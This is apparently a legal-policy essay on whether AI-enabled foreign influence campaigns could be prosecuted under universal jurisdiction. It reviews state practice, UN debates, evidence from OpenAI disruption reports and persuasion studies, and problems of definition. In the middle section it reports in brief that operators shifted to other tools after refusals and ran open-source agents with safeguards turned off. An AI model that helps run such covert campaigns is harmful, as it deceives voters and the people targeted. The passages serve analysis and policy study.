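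Governments are still arguing about the terrorism label. The United Nations' *Summaries of meetings* (2026) records another report from the legal committee's working group on terrorism in November 2025. According to webindia123's *India calls for terrorist acts meeting threshold to be recognised as crimes* (2026), India asked the UN in October 2026 to include sufficiently grave terrorist acts within the framework of crimes against humanity. Terrorism would then not need a separate entry on the list, but India also stressed that national courts have the main responsibility for such trials.

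### Belgium and Spain

Belgium and Spain went furthest in using universal jurisdiction against foreign officials. Both retreated under diplomatic pressure, even though their laws covered crimes that already had definitions, such as genocide and war crimes.

A 1993 Belgian law gave the country's courts jurisdiction over grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions wherever they happened, and in 1999 parliament added genocide and crimes against humanity. The suspect did not have to be in Belgium, and victims could start a case by complaining to an investigating judge. In 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans living in Belgium, two of them nuns, for their part in the 1994 genocide.

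Nobody abroad objected much to that trial, but the same law let complainants file cases against the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon, the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the Cuban president Fidel Castro. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled against a Belgian arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister because he had immunity. Complaints in 2003 named former US president George H. W. Bush and General Tommy Franks, who had commanded the invasion of Iraq. That June the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. Belgium's parliament repealed the law in August. Belgian courts now generally need a suspect who is Belgian or lives in Belgium, or a victim who was Belgian or had lived there for three years when the crime took place, unless international law obliges Belgium to prosecute.

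Spain's courts relied on a 1985 law that let them try genocide, terrorism and several other crimes that had no link to Spain. In 1998 the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón had the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet arrested in London. Britain's highest court held that Pinochet could face extradition for torture, but the government sent him home on health grounds in 2000. Spain did convict Adolfo Scilingo, an Argentine naval officer, in 2005 for his part in throwing prisoners from aircraft. That same year Spain's Constitutional Court confirmed that the law required no link to Spain.

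Cases against Israeli, Chinese and American officials then brought complaints from their governments. In 2009 parliament limited the law to cases where the suspect was in Spain, a victim was Spanish or some other relevant link existed. A Spanish court kept investigating Chinese leaders over repression in Tibet because one complainant had become a Spanish citizen, and it ordered the arrest of former president Jiang Zemin. China protested, and in March 2014 parliament cut the law again. For genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, the suspect must now be Spanish, live in Spain, or be in Spain after Spain has refused to extradite him.

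Britain made a smaller change. After a London court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli politician Tzipi Livni in 2009, Parliament required the chief public prosecutor's consent before private complainants could obtain such warrants.

In all three countries the law changed because politicians judged the diplomatic harm too great, not because courts ruled that international law forbade the cases. The changes are therefore better evidence of whom states are willing to try than of the legal limits of universal jurisdiction. A court that tried an official or contractor of a powerful state over an influence campaign could expect the same pressure, and the crime would be much less grave than those Belgium and Spain gave up pursuing.

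### The debate in the UN's legal committee

Governments in the legal committee have debated universal jurisdiction every year since 2009 but still have not agreed on a list of crimes. The committee's working group divided the subject into the purpose of universal jurisdiction, the crimes it covers and the conditions for using it.

The United Nations' *Summary record of the 12th meeting* (2024) gives the positions that the main groups took in October 2023. Uganda, speaking for the African Group, objected to individual judges outside Africa indicting serving African presidents and ministers. The group did not object to joint action by states through international bodies, and it said that universal jurisdiction had worked in Africa where the governments concerned had consented. Iran, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted to avoid any "unwarranted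 expansion" of the list of crimes covered and proposed considering a body to monitor abuse.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand named piracy, genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity, slavery and torture as crimes for which universal jurisdiction is well established. The Nordic countries cautioned against drawing up an exhaustive list, which would make it harder to add crimes later, so the lack of a list is partly deliberate.

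The EU takes a middle position. Its *EU Statement* (2025) describes universal jurisdiction as an exceptional tool, for use when states with a closer connection will not or cannot prosecute and no international court has jurisdiction. The EU also wants governments to align their definitions of international crimes. The Red Cross is more supportive of wider use. In 2025 it accepted that states may attach conditions, but not to evade their duty to search for suspects, and it acknowledged that states applied the principle unevenly across conflicts.

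In a debate reported in the United Nations' *Concluding Consideration of Universal Jurisdiction*, Eritrea's representative complained that international criminal law seems to apply only to foreigners from weak states that cannot retaliate against the prosecuting government. Governments with poor human rights records have obvious reasons to make this argument, but the Belgian and Spanish retreats support it, since both parliaments acted after pressure from powerful countries.

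In 2018, the International Law Commission recommended adding universal criminal jurisdiction to its long-term programme of work. Latin American and Caribbean states welcomed the idea, while the Non-Aligned Movement called it premature to request a study. According to the United Nations, Russia said in 2021 that states had less controversial means, such as treaties, and that the committee would struggle to make progress with the material before it. The Assembly's 2024 resolution recognises a "diversity of views" and concerns about abuse. The committee adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote, which was possible because the resolution settled none of these disagreements.

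The committee returned to the subject in October 2026. That session's working group was given a question about related concepts, which does not require agreement on any crime. Only five governments, Argentina, Guatemala, Malaysia, Qatar and Tunisia, are listed on the United Nations page for the session as having made written submissions. After seventeen years the committee was still discussing what the term means, so it is unlikely to reach agreement on influence operations. Vietnam told the committee in 2025 that extending the principle beyond the most serious crimes would damage its legitimacy and risk politicising it, and several other governments have taken similar positions.

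### More trials for the same crimes

The talks and the list of crimes can fairly be described as stalled, though the list has grown slightly. For example, a 2006 convention requires its parties to extradite or prosecute people suspected of enforced disappearance, the secret detention of people whose fate officials then conceal. The number of trials has grown much more than the list has.

The legal scholar Máximo Langer counted complaints and cases from the Eichmann trial up to about 2010. According to Kontorovich's summary, the study found 1,051 possible defendants and 32 trials, a rate of about 3 percent. The defendants in 24 of the 32 trials were Nazis, Rwandans or people from the former Yugoslavia. Many complaints probably left no public record, which would make the true rate lower.

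Langer and Mackenzie Eason returned to the question in *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (2019) and found that trials had become more numerous and more regular from year to year, with cases coming from more parts of the world. The likely causes they named included special war crimes units in police forces and prosecutors' offices, the laws that states passed when they joined the International Criminal Court, and the arrival of refugees, who included both witnesses and suspects.

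TRIAL International reported that 13 countries opened 47 cases in 2016, up from 40 in 2015 and 37 in 2014. The 86 cases in its 2026 review are not directly comparable, because the earlier figures count only newly opened cases. Even so, the numbers are hard to reconcile with the view, common after 2003, that universal jurisdiction was dying.

Some recent defendants held high office. In 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former colonel in Syrian intelligence, to life in prison for crimes against humanity. In 2024 a Swiss court sentenced Ousman Sonko, a former interior minister of The Gambia, to twenty years. Both men had left their posts and sought refuge in Europe, and neither had a government willing to oppose his prosecution.

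### The interests of the trying state

Kontorovich's 2019 study extends his argument about self-interest from piracy to atrocities. He looked at nearly all known universal jurisdiction cases over two hundred years and found that the state holding the trial almost always had a particular interest in the crime or the defendant. He calls these uses parochial.

The piracy cases are his best evidence. In 2011 South Korean commandos recaptured the tanker *Samho Jewelry* from Somali pirates, and Korea tried the survivors. The ship was Norwegian-owned and flew Malta's flag, but a Korean company operated it and Koreans were the largest group in its crew, so Korea had its own interest in the trial. Korea relied on universal jurisdiction because its courts had no jurisdiction over Maltese ships and it did not recognise jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality. Even so, it first tried to save money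 by having Oman or another country in the region hold the trial. Japan likewise tried pirates who had seized a Bahamian-flagged tanker, because a Japanese company operated the ship.

Kenya, Seychelles and Mauritius together tried 328 suspects in 31 cases for attacks on foreign ships, under agreements that gave them courtrooms, prisons and training. Kontorovich calls this "universality for hire". Other states, by contrast, prosecuted when pirates shot at their own patrols.

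He points to migration to explain the atrocity cases. Apart from some older Yugoslav and Rwandan cases, every universal jurisdiction case he found in Europe over about five years concerned someone who had sought asylum or residence in the prosecuting country. Human rights law often forbids sending such people home. In 2017 an English court blocked the return of several men to Rwanda, where they were wanted over the genocide, because it doubted they would get a fair trial. The judges noted that this made a British prosecution more urgent. Without a trial, the suspects would stay, perhaps among refugees who had fled from them.

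Kontorovich's argument is weaker here than it is on piracy. The Korean operator already had a stake in the tanker when the pirates attacked, while a Syrian officer moved to Germany after his crimes. Under the AU-EU experts' definition, the later move creates no link, so Germany's case against him is a genuine use of universal jurisdiction. For these cases, Kontorovich has shown only a motive to prosecute, and that motive does not always lead to trials. He notes that Jordan and Turkey took in far more Syrians and Iraqis than most of Europe did and have not held such trials.

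His finding still helps predict who would prosecute an influence campaign. The employee police stopped at State E's airport had not settled there, and the campaign had not affected E's companies or citizens. If he had asked for asylum, E would have had a reason to decide what to do with him, but the trials of asylum seekers so far have concerned torture, murder and other grave violence. E's easiest course would be to let a traveller in transit, accused of running false accounts, catch his flight.

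## How much harm AI-enabled campaigns have been shown to do

State E would have more reason to hold the employee if campaigns like his did damage comparable to that of torture or piracy. Anyone who wants to add influence operations to the list of crimes under universal jurisdiction needs evidence that they cause grave harm, as atrocities do, or at least harm that many states share, as piracy does.

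The available evidence measures the output of AI-enabled campaigns (the posts, articles and accounts they produce), their audience (how many people see that material) and their effect (how far it changes those people's opinions or votes). A campaign can publish ten thousand posts that nobody reads, or reach a million people without changing their minds. AI has plainly increased output, but the evidence on audience is mixed and the evidence of effect in real campaigns is thin.

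### What AI does in a campaign

Operators now use AI from the planning stage on. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists drafted the doctrine for their campaigns with Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, linked some of its users to Chinese police work that included planning influence campaigns and drafting forged documents. When the model refused requests, related work continued with other tools.

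Accounts tied to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, used ChatGPT for the simpler tasks of writing posts and translating them for several platforms. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, possibly run by a marketing company, that targeted Africa and Britain. Its operators also used other companies' AI tools to make YouTube videos.

A campaign needs believable authors as well as text. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic work under the wrong names and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. ChatGPT helped the operators write the social media posts that sent people to the website, as Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian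 ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* explains, but it did not write the website itself.

Operators also use AI for clerical work. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China, whose operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators asked ChatGPT to write code for logging in to accounts and managing replies on several platforms, and to polish reports on their own work.

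Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had gone further in recent months and let AI agents run the accounts. The operators used Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases turned off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. American officials said these were among the first campaigns in which agents had handled every stage. The reporters described the results as crude.

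### Two campaigns OpenAI exposed in October 2026

The best-documented recent cases are in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. The company had banned one group of accounts from Russia and another from Iran.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hid behind the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and the region, and ran it under the invented identity of a woman named Mia Clark. Under that name they hired and paid local researchers, who wrote much of what the centre published. The researchers apparently did honest work and did not know that their employer was Russian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts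 for audio recordings. Some of these spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. However, the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

Their most successful trick was in Peru. By their own account, in May 2026 they emailed schools in the name of Lima's education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Ukrainian nationalists admire Bandera for his fight for independence, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the story then reached a Polish news site and prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

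The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, each supposedly from a Western country, and offered their articles to editors. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches. The articles were published more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI thought the work looked like a firm's campaign for hire but could not identify the firm.

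OpenAI rated these operations on the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that prompts a government to act or calls for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings.

| Activity | Output | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
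| Russian operation | More than 60 articles from the research centre, plus forged emails, documents and recordings | Press in Peru and Poland, and a European politician | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Almost 100 articles under seven false names | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

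No operation that OpenAI had previously disrupted had been rated 5. The rating measures how far a story travelled, not whether anyone believed it. The Polish politician belonged to a camp with old grievances about Bandera, so the story may have given him an occasion to speak without changing his views. The operators' own claims are also unreliable. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that in some of their reports they exaggerated successes or took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

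Mass commenting, the task that AI makes easiest, received the lowest rating. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and it found that those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. It judged that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Forged letters and front organisations are old methods, and both still depend on schools or newspapers that the operators do not run.

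Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the operators behind the Iranian articles English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that they would have struggled more a few years ago. AI can therefore help a small team writing in a foreign language reach a wider audience as well as produce more.

### Experiments on persuasion

Two papers published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, tested whether AI can change political opinions. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale. They then chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, instructed to argue for one side of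 one of 707 issues, and rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points. Giving models information about each participant added less than half a point, which is some evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people with personalized messages. Telling models to fill their arguments with facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A small open model was about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o after the researchers trained a second model to pick its most persuasive replies, so an operator who wants a persuasive chatbot may not need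 a model from a leading AI company.

Most influence operations publish posts and articles rather than hold conversations, so the results for written messages may be more relevant. Some participants only read a 200-word message by the AI. Conversation was more persuasive than reading by 2.9 points (41 percent) for one model and 3.6 points (52 percent) for another. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of conversation remained.

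In the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Candidate ratings moved by nearly four points in the United States and by more in Canada and Poland, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Can Shift Voter Preferences*, and opinion on the Massachusetts measure moved by 10 to 15 points. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Commenting on the work in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) pointed out that even modest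 shifts can matter a great deal in close races.

Voters meet a covert campaign under different conditions from the participants in these experiments. The British participants were paid crowd workers who had agreed to take part, whereas someone scrolling past a stranger's post has no reason to stop. The American, Canadian and Polish participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned in its press summary that the effects might not carry over to real politics. These participants also heard one side at a time, while a voter hears from both candidates, the news and friends. A real campaign could also be more persuasive in some ways, because it hides who is speaking, which may lower people's guard, and can reach them repeatedly for months.

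The largest difference between the experiments and a real campaign is in audience, since the experimenters could be sure every participant received the argument. Suppose a campaign drew 1% of voters into a conversation and changed the votes of 4% of them. Both figures are invented, and the second is generous, because a four-point change in a rating is not the same as a changed vote. In an electorate of ten million, 4,000 people would switch, which could decide a very close election but few others.

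*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants either talked to a chatbot about one of three policies or watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The two were about equally persuasive. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots had larger effects than video advertisements typically have, so the two studies do not quite agree. Neither provides evidence that AI can influence voters in ways that ordinary campaigning cannot.

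### Elections from 2016 to 2026

The most careful study of a real campaign examined one that predates generative AI. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched the answers of 1,496 Americans, who had completed several surveys during the 2016 election, to the posts in their Twitter feeds. It estimated that at least 32 million American users may have seen posts from the Russian accounts.

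One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who least needed persuading to vote for Trump, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user saw about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.

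The study gives a good reason not to read millions of views as evidence of millions of changed minds. It does not settle what happened in 2016, because it covers one platform and a survey of this size could miss an effect of a fraction of a point. It also leaves out the stolen Democratic Party emails, which reached voters largely through the ordinary news.

Reports on the 2026 US midterm elections mainly describe the material that campaigns produced. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, describes two waves of apparently AI-generated videos in September. They made false or unsupported claims about Democratic candidates for the Senate, and some imitated CNN or BBC reports. The analysis company Graphika attributed them to a Kremlin-linked operation. American officials considered the Russian effort less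 extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones and had found no attempt to tamper with voting equipment. The officials were also concerned that foreign governments might use AI to plan campaigns against the midterms, but *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in October that it was unclear whether any were doing so.

One episode suggests that influence campaigns have a newer way to reach voters, through AI chatbots. On October 20, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who doubts a video and asks a chatbot about it may trust the answer more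 than the video. The false accusation also wronged Talarico, whatever its effect on the vote.

Spain's general election on November 29 produced similar evidence. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), citing Spanish fact-checkers, reports that a quarter of the false claims they debunked alleged electoral fraud, as did one in five of nearly 1,200 election videos on TikTok. AI-generated videos and fake polls targeted candidates on all sides. The figures count claims and videos, not viewers or effects on votes, and they do not separate foreign campaigns from rumours spread by Spaniards.

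Researchers at Clemson University have tried to measure attention, which falls between audience size and effect, by tracking how invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread through social media and into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview with two of the researchers by explaining that Russian campaigns now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. A search is better evidence of attention than a view because the person has chosen to look something up, but people also search for stories they doubt. A law against influencing what people talk about would also be hard to defend.

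### Swarms of AI agents

Evidence from past campaigns may be a poor guide to future harm if AI agents change how campaigns work. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that "swarms" of agents could threaten democracy. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) defines a swarm as a persistent group of coordinated agents that adapt to platform feedback and disguise an organised campaign as ordinary social life.

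The older fake accounts mostly repeated a message, which helped platforms find them. Agents in a swarm could each have a consistent personality, join a community for months before mentioning politics, and drop arguments that get no response. No single message would look suspicious. A reader might resist every argument and still conclude that most neighbours hold a certain view, because dozens of accounts that look like neighbours express it. Neither the persuasion experiments nor the 2016 study tested this effect. A swarm would also cost little more to run in ten countries than in one, so it could increase the number of states harmed as well as the harm to each.

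The evidence on swarms still comes mostly from simulations. Schroeder built a simulated platform, ran campaigns on it with up to 100,000 agents, and recorded who saw what and how their beliefs changed. These people were also simulated, and their beliefs followed rules set in the simulation. This is useful for studying how a campaign might unfold and for testing defences, but it cannot show how many real people would change their minds.

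The campaigns that *The New York Times* described come closest to a real swarm. They show that agents can already open and run accounts without much help, and models have improved so quickly that crude work in 2026 is weak evidence about what agents will do in 2028. The more lasting doubt is whether agents can get real people to listen. Hundreds of them can write to each other all day without reaching anyone else, and the Iranian operators' comments drew little response. Better agents may be able to build a following slowly, but nobody has yet documented a swarm that did.

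Public evidence is also biased, because companies and researchers describe only the campaigns they catch, and an operation good enough to change an election might be good enough to stay hidden. That possibility is a reason to keep looking, and perhaps to be less confident that effects are small. It cannot justify a criminal law on its own, since the same argument would support almost any accusation.

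### Comparison with crimes already on the list

The crimes that any state may try involve harm that a court can see, such as the torture of a prisoner or the robbery of a ship. The documented harms of AI-enabled campaigns are that they deceived schools and editors, led researchers to work unknowingly for a foreign power, falsely accused a candidate and made governments issue denials. Some of these wrongs are serious, but none is close to torture, and no study has shown that an AI-enabled campaign changed the result of an election.

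Criminal law can punish acts that cause no damage. Pirates who fail to rob anyone are still guilty of piracy, and a hijacker is guilty even if every passenger gets home. A supporter of universal jurisdiction could argue that influence operations should be treated the same way, and the point is sound for an individual trial. But governments were willing to punish failed robberies at sea because successful ones were common and plainly harmful, and no comparable successes have been shown for influence operations.

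A campaign that stirred up mass violence could cause far worse harm. Prosecutors would not need a new crime in that case, because the Genocide Convention already requires states to punish direct and public incitement to genocide, whether a person or a machine wrote the words.

The case for universal jurisdiction is stronger on the number of states affected. Recent operations have targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru, Ukraine, the United States, Britain and countries in Africa, and AI translation makes it easy to add more. But the harm is not shared as it was with piracy. Pirates robbed the ships of governments that agreed on little else, while a campaign against Ukraine's reputation hurts some governments and pleases others.

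## Whether an influence operation can be defined as a crime

Governments that disagree about the harm a campaign did might still agree to ban a specific act, as they did in the hijacking convention. They would first have to agree on a definition of the act. Piracy has long had a settled definition. In *Yousef*, the court refused universal jurisdiction over terrorism partly because terrorism had no agreed definition.

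People need to know in advance what the law forbids. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty that most states have joined, bars a conviction for anything that was not a crime under national or international law at the time. A vague offence gets around this rule because officials can decide afterwards what it covers, and they may well include their critics. Vagueness is more dangerous under universal jurisdiction, because a defendant may never have visited the country that tries him or had any reason to read its laws. The crime therefore has to be one he would recognise anywhere, such as robbing a ship.

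European governments have recently looked for a workable offence. Experts from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026). It covers "foreign information manipulation and interference", the official European name for covert foreign campaigns, and starts from an EU description of it as "mostly non-illegal patterns of behaviour". Its model case is Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that copied the websites of real news outlets and public institutions in several EU countries and filled the copies with misleading stories about elections and Ukraine.

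The experts wrote that any offence must be clear, foreseeable and reserved for the most harmful conduct. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant understood what he was doing, acted covertly and meant to cause serious harm. The experts could not agree whether to recommend an offence. Those in favour thought shared offences would make extradition and the exchange of evidence easier. But their examples were sabotage, corruption, cybercrime, money laundering, illegal campaign finance and organised crime, none of which consists of publishing something.

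In May 2026 the Council of Europe's foreign ministers asked for proposals for a legal instrument. *Committee of Ministers Give Green Light to CoE Action on Information Manipulation* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that in June delegates were still divided over whether it should be binding and had not settled the role of criminal law. A senior Council official had already told them that any criminal provisions would be optional. If the 46 member states will not bind themselves to an offence, a worldwide one is unlikely to be agreed soon.

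### Six possible elements

A drafter could define the offence by any of several features that people object to in influence operations. Each definition would cover some real campaigns, but would also cover lawful conduct and miss other campaigns.

| Element | A campaign it covers | A lawful activity it also covers | A campaign it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The video that falsely accused James Talarico in Texas | Satire | False accounts that share only accurate stories, picked to hurt one party |
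| Hidden identity | The Russian-run Social Research Center and its invented "Mia Clark" | Exile journalists who write under false names | A state broadcaster that airs invented stories under its own name |
| Foreign direction | Doppelgänger | State broadcasters, and charities that run projects for a foreign government | The same methods used by a party at home |
| Coercion | Threatening emails that Iranian hackers sent to American voters in 2020 | A strike or consumer boycott | The forged emails to schools in Peru |
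| Use of AI | The Iranian articles that ChatGPT polished | An exile newspaper that translates its articles with AI | The Internet Research Agency's accounts in 2016 |
| Intent to disrupt an election | Doppelgänger's stories before the 2024 European elections | A call to boycott a rigged vote | The Russian campaign in Latin America against Ukraine's reputation |

The most obvious way to define the offence is by falsehood. During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a lawyer named Sergey Salov distributed a few copies of a forged newspaper that reported the president's death, and a Ukrainian court gave him a suspended sentence of five years. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may protect voters from false information but found that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. He had not produced the newspaper, he had only eight copies,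 and nobody had proved that he meant to deceive voters. Doppelgänger did much the same as the newspaper's forger, on a far larger scale. An offence would therefore have to distinguish the people who forge a story from the many who pass it on.

Experts on these campaigns do not treat falsehood as essential. The Council of Europe group wrote that manipulators may use true information, since what matters is how they deploy it. Pijpers (2025), in *Disinformation in cyberspace*, defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading, but adds that leaving out essential facts can deceive, and that even factual news can count if it comes through an unexpected or dubious outlet. These definitions are sensible descriptions of propaganda, but they would be unusable as a criminal offence, because editors leave out facts every day and could not know when they had committed a crime.

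Governments could also abuse a ban on falsehood. When China proposed one for the UN cybercrime treaty, Bannelier (2023) warned in *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Should Not Become a Tool for Political Control* that officials could call criticism of their policies disinformation and order platforms to remove it.

Hidden identity is a better criterion because it separates influence operations from open propaganda. But many people whom the law ought to protect also conceal who they are. Dissidents use false names to stay out of prison or to protect relatives at home. Parody also hides its source, at least briefly. In 2008 the Yes Men, an American prankster group, handed out a fake edition of *The New York Times* that announced the end of the Iraq war. An offence of impersonating a news outlet would cover Doppelgänger, and probably more current operations than any narrower crime. But its drafters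 would need an exception for parody that propagandists could not exploit.

Foreign direction has the worst record in practice as a criterion for the crime. A 2012 Russian law required non-governmental organisations that took foreign money and engaged in "political activity" to register as foreign agents. In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that the law was too unpredictable, left officials too much discretion and violated freedom of association. The Council of Europe experts advised governments to avoid terms such as "foreign power" and "agent of foreign principal" in registration laws, because these terms are hard to define and stigmatise the people they label. Some states have nevertheless made foreign interference a crime. In 2024 Norway created an offence aimed at influence by foreign intelligence services, which is narrower than a rule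 about foreign money.

Coercion is easier to define because criminal codes already punish threats. The Iranian emails of 2020 posed as messages from the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, and threatened Democratic voters with a visit if they did not vote for Trump. Most campaigns threaten nobody, so a crime that requires coercion would not cover them. International lawyers also use "coercion" in a different sense, for pressure by one state on another.

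The use of AI has little to do with what makes a campaign wrong. The definition of piracy in Article 101 does not depend on the weapons used, and a deceived reader is no worse off because a machine wrote the lie. Making AI use an element of the crime would also let operators escape liability by going back to human writers. AI use might instead justify a longer sentence, just as several European countries punish a crime more heavily when it is committed for a foreign state.

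Elections seem to deserve special protection, and in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may have to act when a hostile government threatens them. The court left the choice of means largely to the state. A crime of "disrupting" an election is hard to define because the word could also cover legitimate activity. Every candidate hopes to change the result, foreign newspapers endorse candidates, and reporters publish scandals just before a vote because that is when voters want to know. Intent is also hard to establish for hired staff, since an employee of a firm that sells campaigns may want only his wages and may not care who wins.

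### Combining the elements

Testing each element separately somewhat understates how well a definition can work, because real statutes combine them. Britain's National Security Act 2023, for example, makes it an offence to interfere in British public life for a foreign power through another crime, coercion or misrepresentation. Misrepresentation can include lying about one's identity or presenting true facts in a misleading way. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Because a prosecutor must prove the foreign connection, the improper method and the intended effect, the offence excludes most of the lawful activities in the table.

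Britain's offence shows that a country can write a definition for its own courts, but such a definition is much less suitable for universal jurisdiction, because every government could prosecute under it. Suppose an exile newspaper lives on a grant from a foreign government, gives its reporters false names and translates its articles with AI. A week before a vote in its home country, it publishes a corruption story that the ruling party there calls a lie. A hostile prosecutor could argue that the newspaper meets every element in the table except coercion. The home country may already claim the right to try the editor, but under universal jurisdiction any government friendly to it could also do so if the editor passed through one of its airports. Adding elements therefore does not solve the problem, because exile media and covert campaigns share so many of them.

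### What the ICCPR allows

Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2011 that such a law must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. It added that the treaty does not permit a general ban on mistaken opinions or incorrect accounts of past events.

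An official who runs a covert campaign probably cannot invoke article 19 on his government's behalf, because the right belongs to individuals, but his readers can invoke it on their own behalf. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result under the American constitution in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), striking down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Council of Europe experts wrote that covert foreign campaigns are by their nature not a legitimate exercise of human rights, but also that information manipulation may involve lawful expression. The second statement is the safer guide for a criminal court, because it tries a person for particular acts.

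Article 20 is the exception because it requires governments to prohibit propaganda for war, and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Human Rights Committee holds that even these bans must pass the tests in article 19. The United States, Britain and the Nordic countries, among others, limited their acceptance of article 20 when they joined the treaty, so governments do not fully agree even on these bans. A campaign that stirs up hatred against a minority may fall under the article, but lying about a candidate or posing as a local voter does not.

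### The 1936 broadcasting convention

Governments have tried once before to write a treaty against cross-border propaganda. In 1936, when radio was the new technology, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, sponsored a convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace. The states that joined promised to stop stations on their territory from inciting war or inciting people elsewhere to disturb internal order or security. They also promised to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the people responsible knew, or should have known, were incorrect.

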